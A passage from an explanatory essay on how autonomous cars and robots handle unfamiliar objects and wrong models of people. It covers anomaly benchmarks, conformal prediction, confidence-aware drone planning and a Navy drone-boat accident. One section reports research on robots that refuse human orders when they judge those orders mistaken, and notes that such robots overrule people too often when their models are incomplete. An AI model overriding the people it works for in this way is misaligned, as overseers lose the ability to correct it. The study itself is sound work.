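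The oldest test, *Lost and Found* (2016), has 112 stereo video sequences showing 37 kinds of obstacle in 13 street settings. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), Blum, Sarlin and colleagues pasted cows, sofas, aeroplanes and other objects into Cityscapes photographs. They added fog to some pictures so that nobody could find the pasted object by comparing it with the original picture. Another part of Fishyscapes uses relabelled photographs from Lost and Found. For a third part, they planned to paste in new objects from the web every three months, to expose methods that developers had tuned to the old ones.

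*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) used only real photographs and kept the correct answers private. Its anomaly track has 100 pictures from the web, with 26 types of object that can appear anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track has 327 pictures of objects on the road ahead, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

The Lost and Found dataset also includes people among its hazards, according to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023). Fishyscapes leaves out the sequences with children and bicycles because Cityscapes already has classes for them, and SegmentMeIfYouCan also excludes anything that fits a Cityscapes class from its anomalies. A high score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that software would detect a person in a carnival costume or under a blanket.

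The two main measures in these tests are average precision and the false-positive rate. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are unexpected, averaged over all settings of the detector, from strict to lenient. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when it is set leniently enough to catch 95% of the unexpected ones.

Small differences in the false-positive rate matter because unexpected objects occupy few pixels. On the obstacle track, obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels and ordinary road covers 39%; the rest don't count toward the score. At a false-positive rate of 16.6%, fewer than 2% of the pixels a detector flags are obstacles, compared with roughly 81% at a rate of 0.07%.

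### Where the best methods stand

When SegmentMeIfYouCan opened in 2021, the simplest method had an average precision of 28% on the anomaly track. The best had 85.5%, with a false-positive rate of 15%. The table shows stronger methods from 2024 to 2026, with average precision first and false-positive rate second, both in per cent. Most of the figures come from *LARAD* by Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), who developed the method in the last row. The VL-Anomaly figures come from its developers' paper, *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

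| Method | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 | 74.8 / 2.7 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9 / 4.9 | 95.3 / 0.07 | – |
| OoDDINO | 85.6 / 7.7 | 94.5 / 0.05 | – |
| VL-Anomaly | 95.1 / 3.5 | 91.0 / 0.6 | – |
| PixOOD | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 | 93.6 / 0.5 |
| LARAD | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 | 77.8 / 11.6 |

No method is best on every benchmark. PixOOD is far ahead on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, but on the anomaly track it flags more than half of the ordinary pixels. UNO, from 2024, still has the lowest false-positive rate on that track. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker result on Fishyscapes Lost & Found to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects.

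A method can also score well on pixels and still miss many objects, because large objects cover more pixels than small ones. In 2021, the best method on the obstacle track had a pixel-level average precision of 85%, but it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles and reported 151 that weren't there, even when the researchers counted a loose overlap as a hit. Mu and colleagues give only pixel scores for the newer methods, so it isn't clear how many objects those methods miss.

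Two of the newer methods use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, which measures how well a picture matches a phrase. VL-Anomaly compares parts of the scene with learned descriptions of the 19 known classes, to avoid flagging an odd-looking cloud or tree as an anomaly. Its false-positive rate on the anomaly track is 3.5%, compared with 14.6% for Mask2Anomaly, an earlier method that doesn't use language. On the obstacle track, which scores only the road and so excludes trees and clouds, VL-Anomaly's rate is higher than Mask2Anomaly's, at 0.6% compared with 0.2%.

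Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, use CLIP as a filter. Their software outlines the road and looks for gaps inside the outline, which are areas the network did not label as road. If CLIP assigns a gap to a known class with more than 80% confidence, the software lowers the gap's anomaly score to 0.05. Otherwise it raises the score to 0.99. This removes many false alarms caused by ordinary cars, but "road" is also a known class, so the software would miss a grey mattress that CLIP classified as road with that confidence.

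CLIP is small compared with the vision-language models that now answer questions about pictures, and there appear to be few results for those models on these tests. Mu and colleagues argue that vision-language methods have trouble judging whether an object is in the right place. A traffic cone is a hazard in the lane but not beside the road, though it looks the same in both places. To teach their network the difference, they made over 6,000 training pictures by moving background objects from Cityscapes scenes onto the road.

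Results for lidar are much worse. Nekrasov and colleagues drove past chairs, buckets and other objects with a high-resolution lidar. Each scan contains about 100,000 points, and only a few dozen belong to the unexpected object. The best of five methods had a false-positive rate of 58%. In one scan, the network labelled a chair on the road "other-vehicle" with high certainty.

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojir and colleagues, 2025) tested current camera-based methods under changes of location, camera and lighting. It found that they need to improve at handling new settings and at outlining small and large objects. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) proposes another test with more varied weather and driving scenes. Chan and colleagues warn against treating a score on their own test as a safety guarantee.

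### Why a network can be confident about something new

Blum and colleagues show a network labelling a tiger "person" with high confidence. The reason lies partly in how a network calculates its confidence. For each class k it produces a raw score z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / sum of exp(z) over all the classes

A classifier's softmax probabilities always add up to 100% across the known classes, so nothing is left for "none of these". They also depend only on the gaps between the classifier's scores. Suppose the classes are person, car and road. A pedestrian gets the scores 12, 6 and 5, and a tiger gets 7, 1 and 0. The tiger's scores are all much lower, but the gaps are the same, so both objects come out as 99.7% "person".

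Training adds to the problem because it rewards the network for separating the known classes. Having legs and no wheels separates people from cars very well, but a tiger also has legs and no wheels, so the network can mistake it for a person. In many common networks, the raw scores also change linearly as an input moves farther from the training data, once it is far enough away. The gaps between the scores can then keep growing, and the confidence approaches 100%.

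The simplest detector flags an object when its highest softmax probability is low, which would miss the tiger. An energy score uses the size of the raw scores as well:

energy = −ln(sum of exp(z) over all the classes)

The pedestrian's energy is about −12 and the tiger's about −7, so a threshold of −10 would flag the tiger but not the pedestrian. The threshold works only if unfamiliar objects get lower raw scores, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that. Some methods therefore train the network to give unfamiliar objects a high energy. One of them, PEBAL, reached 49% average precision on the anomaly track but only 5% on the obstacle track. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies the idea to lidar.

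Training a network to detect unfamiliar objects requires examples of them. Developers usually cut objects out of other photo collections and paste them into street scenes, as the best method of 2021 did. Mu and colleagues object that a network may learn to notice the foreign texture of a pasted object and then miss a dustbin that looks natural in the street.

### Distance, disagreement and a second sensor

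Other detectors use the numbers, called features, that the network computes for each pixel or object just before the final scores. Objects of the same class tend to have similar features, so a detector can store the average features of each class and flag an object that is far from all of them. The usual measure, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much a class normally varies. If cars vary a lot in one feature and hardly at all in another, a difference in the second feature counts for much more than an equal difference in the first.

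Unfamiliar surroundings can also produce unusual features. Chan and colleagues found that new road surfaces caused errors in methods that rely on the statistics of the Cityscapes dataset. One of these methods, which estimates how common a set of features is, detected almost 11,000 false obstacles in the 327 pictures of the obstacle track, or about 34 per picture.

Several networks trained separately should give similar predictions for familiar objects, because they all learned from examples of them, but may give different predictions for unfamiliar ones. If one network gives "car" a probability of 99% and another gives "person" 99%, their average is 50–50, although each prediction is confident. If both predict 50–50, the average is the same, but they agree that the object is ambiguous. Detectors separate the two cases by subtracting the networks' average uncertainty from the uncertainty of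 their average prediction. The result is 0.92 bits in the first case and zero in the second.

Networks trained on the same data often make the same mistake. In the 2021 camera tests, a group of networks did worse than a single network's softmax confidence. But in the lidar tests by Nekrasov and colleagues, a group of three had the lowest false-positive rate, which the researchers attribute to disagreements among the networks.

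A second sensor can help even if every network gives the wrong label. If the camera software labels an area "road" but lidar returns show something standing 40 centimetres above it, the car can detect the obstacle without identifying it. Cruise's "occupied space" rule worked on a similar principle. Chan and colleagues tested their camera methods on a multi-sensor dataset of small obstacles, recorded partly in poor light, and all the methods did badly. Lidar should be most useful in such cases.

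The benefit of adding a second sensor depends on the two failing at different times. Suppose each misses 10% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss 1% of obstacles. If half of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, such as heavy spray, both miss about 5%. A system that reacts whenever either sensor reports something also reacts to the false alarms of both.

### Returning a set of classes

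A classifier doesn't have to give a single answer. Conformal prediction turns its scores into a set of possible classes, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. For an error target of 1%, it works like this:

1. Collect 999 labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. For each one, record how badly its true class fits, for instance as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to that class.
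3. Sort the 999 numbers and take the 990th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new object, return every class whose number is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.97, so the set includes every class with a probability of at least 3%. If the classifier gives an object 90% for "bicycle", 8% for "bicyclist" and 2% for "pole", the set contains "bicycle" and "bicyclist", and the car has to allow for a rider.

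The cut-off is at position 990 because (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990. The new object also has a number for its true class, although nobody knows it yet. If the object comes from the same source as the examples, its number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It has a 99% probability of being among the lowest 990, in which case the set contains the true class. This holds even if the classifier is bad, but a bad classifier produces larger sets.

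The guarantee is an average over all possible samples of 999 examples and all the objects that could follow. For nine in ten samples, the long-run error rate is between about 0.5% and 1.6%. The examples must also be exchangeable with the new object, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely. A thousand video frames from one drive don't meet this condition, because many show the same few cars.

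### How an average hides the occupied vehicles

Suppose a system classifies vehicles as "occupied" or "empty" with a 1% error target. If 1% of vehicles are occupied, the system could leave "occupied" out of its prediction set for every one of them and still meet the target, as long as it is right about all the empty ones. If 5% are occupied, it could miss one occupied vehicle in five.

Calibrating on occupied vehicles separately prevents this. The developer collects 999 occupied vehicles and uses the 990th smallest of their numbers as the cut-off. The system then leaves "occupied" out of a new vehicle's set only when the vehicle's number for that class is above the cut-off. On average, it does so for no more than 1% of occupied vehicles. This limit holds even if the share of occupied vehicles changes, which upset the calibration in the first section. The drawback is that more empty vehicles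 also get "occupied" in their sets.

A 1% miss rate may still be too high. In the earlier table for crew detectors, the limit was 0.86% where 10% of vehicles have people aboard. With 999 occupied examples, the strictest possible target is 0.1%. The cut-off is then the largest of the 999 numbers, so one unusual example can determine it, and the real miss rate would be above 0.3% one time in 20.

All these guarantees fail when conditions differ from those during calibration. If the developer calibrated the system in daylight, and 6% of occupied vehicles score above the cut-off after dark, the system misses those vehicles, and the developer cannot detect this from the calibration data.

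An object from outside the class list is an extreme change. The true class of a mattress isn't on the list, so no set can contain it. Sometimes no class fits well enough and the set is empty, which is a useful warning, but the tiger classified as "person" with 99.7% confidence would get the set "person". A developer can instead apply the method to an anomaly score, by scoring 999 ordinary objects and flagging any new object that scores above the 990th smallest of those scores. This guarantees that the system flags no more than 1% of ordinary objects on average, but not that it catches any particular share of unknown objects.

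### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examine whether any algorithm can be guaranteed to detect objects of unknown classes in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper. The algorithm trains only on known objects and is then applied to a mixture of known and unknown ones in unknown proportions. They call detection learnable for a given range of possible worlds if some algorithm approaches the performance of the best available classifier as the training data grow, at a rate that holds in all of those worlds.

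An algorithm can't learn to detect unknown objects if it must work in every possible world, because known and unknown objects may look alike. Suppose a certain blurry shape makes up 10% of the pictures of known objects. In one world, unknown objects never look like this, so the best rule accepts the shape as known. In another, unknown objects are common and nearly all look like this, so the best rule flags it as unknown. The training data contain only known objects and are the same in both worlds, so whatever the algorithm does with the shape will be wrong in one of them, however much data it has.

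Even if known and unknown objects never look exactly alike, a system can't always learn to tell them apart. Fang and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, detection is learnable for standard fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, the training data eventually include almost everything a known object can look like, so whatever is left must be unknown. If the number is infinite, there are always known objects that the system hasn't seen, and these look just as new as the unknown ones. A digital camera can produce only finitely many pictures, but there are so many that training data can't cover nearly all of them in practice.

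Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions, for example that the known objects come from one of a limited number of distributions and that a compatibility condition holds. Roughly, the condition requires that a single classifier can be nearly the best both at sorting the known classes and at rejecting every kind of unknown object. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when unknown objects clearly differ from known ones in both content and style. This result may not cover a mattress in the road, which differs in content but is similar in style because the same camera photographs it on the same street. Fang and colleagues also advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere, which fits the uneven results in the table of methods.

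Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distribution of data the system encounters. Several of the negative results then become positive. For a carmaker this is a weaker guarantee, because it doesn't know that distribution and so can't tell when it has collected enough data.

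### What a car should do about an unknown object

The label "unknown" helps only if the planner responds to it sensibly. Uber's software in Tempe had a class called "other" and treated everything in it as stationary. A safer default is to treat an unknown object near the road as solid, possibly a person, and able to move in any direction. The car can slow down gently while the object is still far away, which gives its sensors time to collect more pixels and lidar points. If the object is still unknown at close range, the car can pass slowly with a wide gap, or stop if there isn't room. An unknown object behind a fence needs no response.

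The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. Using the weights from the Tempe example, failing to respond to a real hazard counts as 1,000 units of harm, a needless emergency stop as 50 and a needless slowdown as 1. Suppose a car meets one dangerous unknown object every 1,000 kilometres and the detector catches all of them.

| Response to every alarm | False alarms tolerable per real hazard | Highest tolerable rate |
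|---|---|---|
| Gentle slowdown | 1,000 | one per kilometre |
| Emergency stop | 20 | one per 50 kilometres |

At 50 km/h, a car that processes ten images a second processes 720 per kilometre. The obstacle track has only 327 images. If a detector raised no false alarms on them, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate is below about one image in 110, so it could still raise six or seven false alarms per kilometre. The software can ignore alarms that last for a single image, which removes those caused by random noise. But a shadow or a patch of fresh tar can trigger the alarm in every image until the car has passed it.

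False alarms also cause a problem that isn't shown in the table. A car that slowed down every kilometre for no visible reason would annoy its passengers and the drivers behind it. Its developers would then be tempted to make the detector less sensitive or to delay the car's response, as Uber's developers did by one second.

When a weapon system can't identify an object, the safe response is normally to hold fire and look for more evidence, which the Gettysburg's crew failed to do. But a car that has slowed down in time can usually wait for a better identification, while an air-defence crew sometimes can't.

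## A robot that lowers its trust in its own model of people

Software can recognise a pedestrian correctly and still be wrong about where she is going. Uber's list of possible goals for pedestrians, for example, left out crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Engineers can add goals to such a list, but it will never include every goal people have. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead describes a robot that keeps a simple model of people, measures how well the model fits a person's recent movements, and gives her more room when the fit is poor.

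In their example, a small drone crosses a room where a person is walking. The drone flies at up to 0.25 metres per second in each direction and the person walks at about 1 metre per second, so the drone has to plan ahead to stay out of her way. The researchers assume that she won't react to it.

### Predicting the next step

The drone's software assumes that the person is heading for a certain goal. It gives each action u that she could take next a score, Q(u), for how well the action serves that goal. In the experiments, the score is minus the length of the shortest route to the goal that begins with that action. The model then gives each action a probability proportional to

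exp(βQ(u))

The number β sets how closely the software expects a person to follow the best route. Researchers usually call it "rationality", but Fisac and colleagues use it to measure how much the software should trust its model of the person. On a web page also titled *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence Based Human Predictions*, Sylvia Herbert, who worked on the project, gives the example of a bee flying into the room. A person who dodges the bee is behaving sensibly, but a model that doesn't account for bees will predict her movements poorly.

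Suppose the goal is 5 metres straight ahead and she can step one metre forward, left, right or back. Her total route is 5 metres if she steps forward, about 6.1 if sideways and 7 if back. The table shows the probabilities for three values of β.

| β | Forward | Left or right (each) | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.99% | 0.002% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 56% | 18% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 26% | 25% | 24% |

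The software repeats this calculation from every place she might reach, and so maps where she could be at each moment over the next few seconds. The map shows a narrow strip leading to the goal when β is high and a wide area all around her when β is low.

### How surprise lowers trust

The software doesn't fix β in advance. It keeps a probability for each of about ten values and updates them whenever it observes a movement. The principle is easier to follow with only two values, a high one that trusts the model and a low one that distrusts it. Suppose that trust in the model starts at 90%, and that the person does something to which the trusted model gives a probability of 2% and the distrusted model 20%. Trust falls to

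(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20) ≈ 47%

After a second step that is just as surprising, it falls to about 8%.

The drone rejects any point on a planned path where the chance of a collision is above 1%. At a point near the person, that chance might be 0.1% under the trusted model and 4% under the distrusted one. At 90% trust, the weighted average is 0.49%, so the drone can fly through. After one surprising step, the average rises to 2.2%, and the drone must go around. By the first section's rule, a 1% limit is right if a collision is 99 times as bad as a detour. That may suit a small drone but would be far too lax for a car.

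Trust recovers when the person goes back to walking as expected. If the trusted model gives each ordinary step a probability of 60% and the distrusted model gives it 20%, five such steps raise trust from 8% to above 90%. But after a long predictable walk, trust falls too slowly. Starting from 90%, twenty ordinary steps would raise it so high that it would take 11 surprising ones to bring it below half. To avoid this, Fisac and colleagues let the probabilities drift back towards equality between one observation and the next, so that old movements count for less.

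### The test with recorded walks

The researchers used motion-capture cameras to record 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups. They then simulated a drone flying across the room while the recorded person walked. One version of the drone inferred β as it flew, a second fixed it at 10, and a third fixed it at 0.05.

| What the drone's model left out | Closest approach to the person | Travel time |
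|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the person walked straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| A coffee spill that the person walked around | Inferred β kept farther away than either fixed value | Inferred β was faster than either |
| The last of the person's three goals | Similar for all three | Inferred β was several seconds faster than either |

Fisac and colleagues conclude that inferring β makes the drone both safer and more efficient when the model is missing an obstacle or a goal. That is true for the spill, but with the missing goal the drone was faster but not safer. They chose the fixed values to mark the two ends of the range, so the test doesn't show how much better inferring β is than using a sensible fixed value in between, such as 1.

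Oddly, the drone that always distrusted its model came closer to people near the spill than the one that adjusted its trust, possibly because a very vague prediction can make every place look safe. The drone's flying area was a square 3.66 metres wide. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in it, the chance of finding her in any particular 30-centimetre square, the size of the zone the drone had to avoid, would be about 0.67%, which is below the 1% limit. The drone also added a margin for its own flying errors, which may have raised the figure above 1%, so this may not be what happened. Even so, if the limit applies to each place separately, lowering β makes the robot more cautious only up to a point.

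The people in the recordings couldn't react to the simulated drone, although the researchers also flew a real one around a walking person. In a follow-up, *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018) flew two drones around two people who had to step around each other. The model predicted each person's movement separately and didn't account for them stepping aside. When the people met, the predictions widened automatically, and one drone waited for a person to pass. The method's main attraction is that nobody had to foresee that particular error.

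### When the robot has a person's preferences wrong

A robot can also be wrong about what a person wants. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that can refuse orders. They think a driverless car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. They prove that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that correctly infers her preferences from her orders does better on average than one that always obeys.

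The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the person's preferences overruled the person too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant preferences to the model did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient than necessary, but the robot still did better than one that always obeyed.

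A robot becomes overconfident when its model leaves out something a person cares about, because choices based on that preference look like mistakes. For example, suppose a robot that books trips considers only speed and price. It can choose a slow and expensive trip, a fast and cheap one, or one halfway between them in both speed and price. The person orders the middle one because it is quiet. No weighting of speed and price makes the middle trip the single best choice, so the robot treats the order as an error and books another trip.

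Orders that no preferences in a robot's model can explain also suggest that the model is missing something. Milli and colleagues use a robot that looks for the preferences that best explain an order. If its model is complete, it can nearly always find preferences that justify an order considered by itself. They therefore have the robot obey the first ten orders and check how many it could have justified separately. If too many fail the check, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when preferences were missing from its model, and just as well when none were.

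Changing β, the level of rationality the robot assumes in the person, wouldn't have achieved this. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts on the best-fitting preferences makes the same choices whatever value of β it uses. They recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, though the results then depend on how good the orders are.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use β to find preferences missing from a robot's model of a person. Their software estimates a β for each preference in the model. If β is low for all of them, none explains what the person is doing. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup. When they kept the cup away from a laptop, a preference the model included, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β for that preference.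 When they kept it away from their own bodies, a preference the model left out, β was low for every preference.

In another test, the people started from a different position, and some of the paths that avoided their bodies happened to avoid the laptop too. The software inferred with high confidence that the people cared about the laptop. β stays high when a wrong model fits the evidence well by coincidence. More varied demonstrations helped because some of them went near the laptop.

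Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people push the arm to correct it during a task. If a correction concerned something the model left out, a robot with a fixed β misinterpreted it and could, for example, change a part of the movement that was already right. Estimating β significantly reduced these errors, and made no difference when the model was complete.

### Asking for help

A robot that finds its model fits badly can ask a person for help. KnowNo, a 2023 method, does this for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A language model suggests several actions, and conformal prediction, explained in the previous section, removes the implausible ones. If one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the exchangeability conformal prediction requires is less plausible in a task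 where each step follows from the last.

KnowNo also assumes that the user always answers correctly, an assumption that *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticizes. Wrong answers can cause mistakes, as when a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a remote employee answered incorrectly. The paper's method designs questions that are easier for people to answer.

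*INSIGHT* (2025) applies the idea to models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. It measures how uncertain the model is about each small piece of its output and trains a second network to recognise patterns in this uncertainty that indicate the robot needs help. Training was most reliable with detailed labels of when help was needed, which take a lot of work to collect.

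A robot can also ask for help too often. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a remote operator supervises a robot exploring difficult terrain, and badly timed interventions add to the operator's workload without improving the result. The software therefore estimates whether intervening would help, considering both the operator's skill and the robot's difficulties.

Suppose a wrong action does 1,000 units of harm, a question does 5 through delay and distraction, and the operator would correct nine errors out of ten. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 5/900, or about 0.56%. If the operator is tired and would correct only half the errors, the threshold rises to 1%. The robot also needs something safe to do while it waits. An arm holding a cup can stop, but a drone hovering in front of a walking person may have to move before anyone replies.

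### Noticing the surprise in time

The software can lower its trust in its model only if it observes the person moving. Fisac and colleagues used motion-capture cameras that measured people's positions about 235 times a second, and Bajcsy and colleagues left sensor errors out of their study. A driverless car must rely on its own sensors. Uber's software discarded an object's history whenever the label changed, so it would have had little to compare with its predictions. If a person was never in view, the software has no movement to compare, and the car needs the methods for hidden areas described earlier.

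Even when a robot tracks a person perfectly, it can lower its trust in its model too late. Someone walking along a kerb, a metre from a car's lane, may behave exactly as predicted until she turns into the road. At 1.5 metres per second, she reaches the lane in about 0.67 seconds. If the software evaluates her movement in half-second steps, it detects only one unexpected step before she gets there, which leaves less than 0.2 seconds to respond. Her predictable walking had raised the robot's trust in the model, but it was poor evidence about whether she would turn.

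Faster computing removes part of the delay. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) run a version of the method on a graphics processor. A simple version on an ordinary processor took 2.5 seconds to predict one person's movements ten steps ahead, and in that time a robot and a walking person can come about 6 metres closer together. The new version took 8 milliseconds. Lu and colleagues still saw near-misses when they tried it with real people, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people not matching the model. People also changed course because of the robot, which the model didn't allow for.

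A robot that reacts in time must also be able to get out of the way. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) states that safety guarantees still depend on, among other things, an accurate model, good observation, fast enough computing and sufficient control over the robot's movement. Fisac's drone needs 1.2 seconds to move 30 centimetres to one side, and a person walks 1.2 metres in that time.

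The choice of warning signal matters too. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested a simulated car that entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. One safety system looked for disagreement among several networks, but the networks all made similar wrong predictions, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's system compares each prediction with what the sensors report next. The prediction error rose sharply on the slippery ground, so the system allowed for worse outcomes and steered away in time. These tests involved no people, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and offers no formal guarantee of safety.

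### When low trust stops the robot

A robot that trusts none of its predictions may find no safe way forward. Lu and colleagues sent their robot through a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people. With several people present, the predictions filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. In *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025), a simulated robot among recorded pedestrians in a narrow corridor found no acceptable path for over a second and backed up.

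Lu and colleagues solved their problem by treating fast movement as almost impossible for anyone the camera detected standing still. This freed up space, but it also brought back the kind of assumption the method was meant to guard against, since a person standing still can start moving at any moment. The software would then have to detect the movement before it could predict further movement.

Cao and Bansal found a similar trade-off in a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they disturbed the model's predictions, a system that treated everything unfamiliar as unsafe had the fewest accidents but often stalled before finishing the task. Their own system finished more often but had more accidents. Stalling is usually better than risking an accident, though stopping a car in traffic can itself be dangerous.

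Lowering β also can't make the robot expect a movement that its model doesn't contain. Fisac's model lets a person stand still or walk at roughly her recent speed, so even at β = 0 it assigns no probability to a sudden sprint. *CoCoNav* (2026), which presents a method for robots in crowds, makes the general point that confidence-aware planning works while the model of human motion remains representative, but that a wrong model can invalidate the areas it marks as uncertain. Its method instead adjusts the size of those areas according to the errors observed so far.

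Designers still have to decide how cautious the robot should become. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), they choose in advance how wide a range of human actions the robot must guard against when trust is low. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) gives them a single setting for how large a departure from its model of people the robot guards against. More pessimistic models of people generally led the robot to avoid them more, but made it somewhat worse at reaching its goal.

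## When the truth is not among the possibilities the system considers

Lowering a robot's trust in its model can't add a prediction that the model lacks. Such a gap may explain why, in a US Navy test in June 2025, a drone boat reportedly tried to keep 80 metres away from everything around it while tied by rope to a crewed towboat.

### The drone boat in Channel Islands Harbor

On the afternoon of 23 June 2025, support boats were towing drone boats out of a marina on the California coast. One drone boat's engine came on, and the drone accelerated past the support boat towing it, capsizing the support boat. The captain ended up in the water but declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy command as saying that the drone had received an "inadvertent command". It did not answer when asked whether that command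 came from a person or a malfunction.

The 80-metre rule comes from a later account of the accident in journalist Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* (2026), quoted in the Isegoria blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). The drone's engine was in neutral, and its self-driving mode was supposed to stay off until the boats were well out to sea. The mode came on anyway, and it required the drone to stay 80 metres from all other objects. The drone sped off with the rope still attached, then crossed back and forth in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. The captain had no way to take control of the drone, which then turned and headed for the towboat at speed. Another captain steered his own vessel between them to protect the man in the water.

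According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the drone's safety lock. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a person with direct knowledge blamed human error and software failures for this accident and another a few weeks later. The software failures included poor communication between the boats' own systems and the self-driving software. L3Harris, which made that software, told Manson that the operator was not its employee.

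The accidental command and the capsizing are well established, but the 80-metre rule seems to rest on Manson's account alone. If she is right, the drone could have detected the towboat perfectly and still done harm. A keep-away rule works only if moving away from an object increases the distance to it. Once a tow rope shorter than 80 metres is taut, moving away just drags the towboat along. The software may have had no way to represent a tow rope, but that is a guess. The rule also doesn't explain why the drone turned back towards the towboat, which Manson says remains unclear.

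Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. These changes make the software less likely to run where its model is wrong, but they don't improve the model.

### Becoming certain of a wrong answer

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, doesn't ensure that a system will eventually discover that something is missing from its model, even if it keeps learning. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) examines what happens when none of the candidates a system considers is true. Under certain conditions, as the data grow, the posterior (the updated probabilities) ends up confined to a set of one or more of those candidates.

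Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show for a much wider range of models that the posterior gathers near the candidates with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse a candidate predicts each observation, on average, than the truth would. For a true rate p and a candidate rate q, it is

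p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose that 2% of the vehicles in an area are occupied, but the system considers only two rates, 0.1% and 20%. Perhaps its designers had data from a storage yard and a busy car park, and assumed that every place would resemble one or the other. The divergences are

0.1%: 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.001) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.999) ≈ 0.041

20%: 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.2) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.8) ≈ 0.153

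The first is smaller, so the system quickly becomes sure that the rate is 0.1%. Suppose it starts with even odds and finds out afterwards whether each vehicle was occupied. Each occupied vehicle multiplies the odds of 20% over 0.1% by 200, and each empty one divides them by about 1.25. After 98 empty vehicles and two occupied ones, the odds are about 71,000 to 1 in favour of 0.1%.

Now suppose that acting on an empty vehicle gains 1 and acting on an occupied one costs 100. By the first section's rule, the system should act only if the chance of occupation is below about 1%. Since it is sure of 0.1%, it acts on every vehicle and expects to gain about 0.90 each time. The true average is

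0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02

The system made better decisions before it had observed any vehicles. It began by treating its two candidate rates of occupied vehicles as equally likely, and their average of about 10% was high enough that it did not act. Fourteen empty vehicles in a row are enough to make it start acting, and if 2% of vehicles are actually occupied, the first fourteen will all be empty about three times in four.

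The outcome depends on where the true rate lies:

| True share of occupied vehicles | Rate the system becomes sure of | What it does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1% | 0.1% | acts | act |
| About 1% to 4% | 0.1% | acts | hold |
| Above about 4% | 20% | holds | hold |

Testing the system in the storage yard and the car park would reveal nothing wrong, because both candidates lead to the right decision there. The wrong decisions occur in places between the two. The divergence measures only how well a candidate predicts, so it doesn't reflect that one kind of mistake is 100 times as bad as the other.

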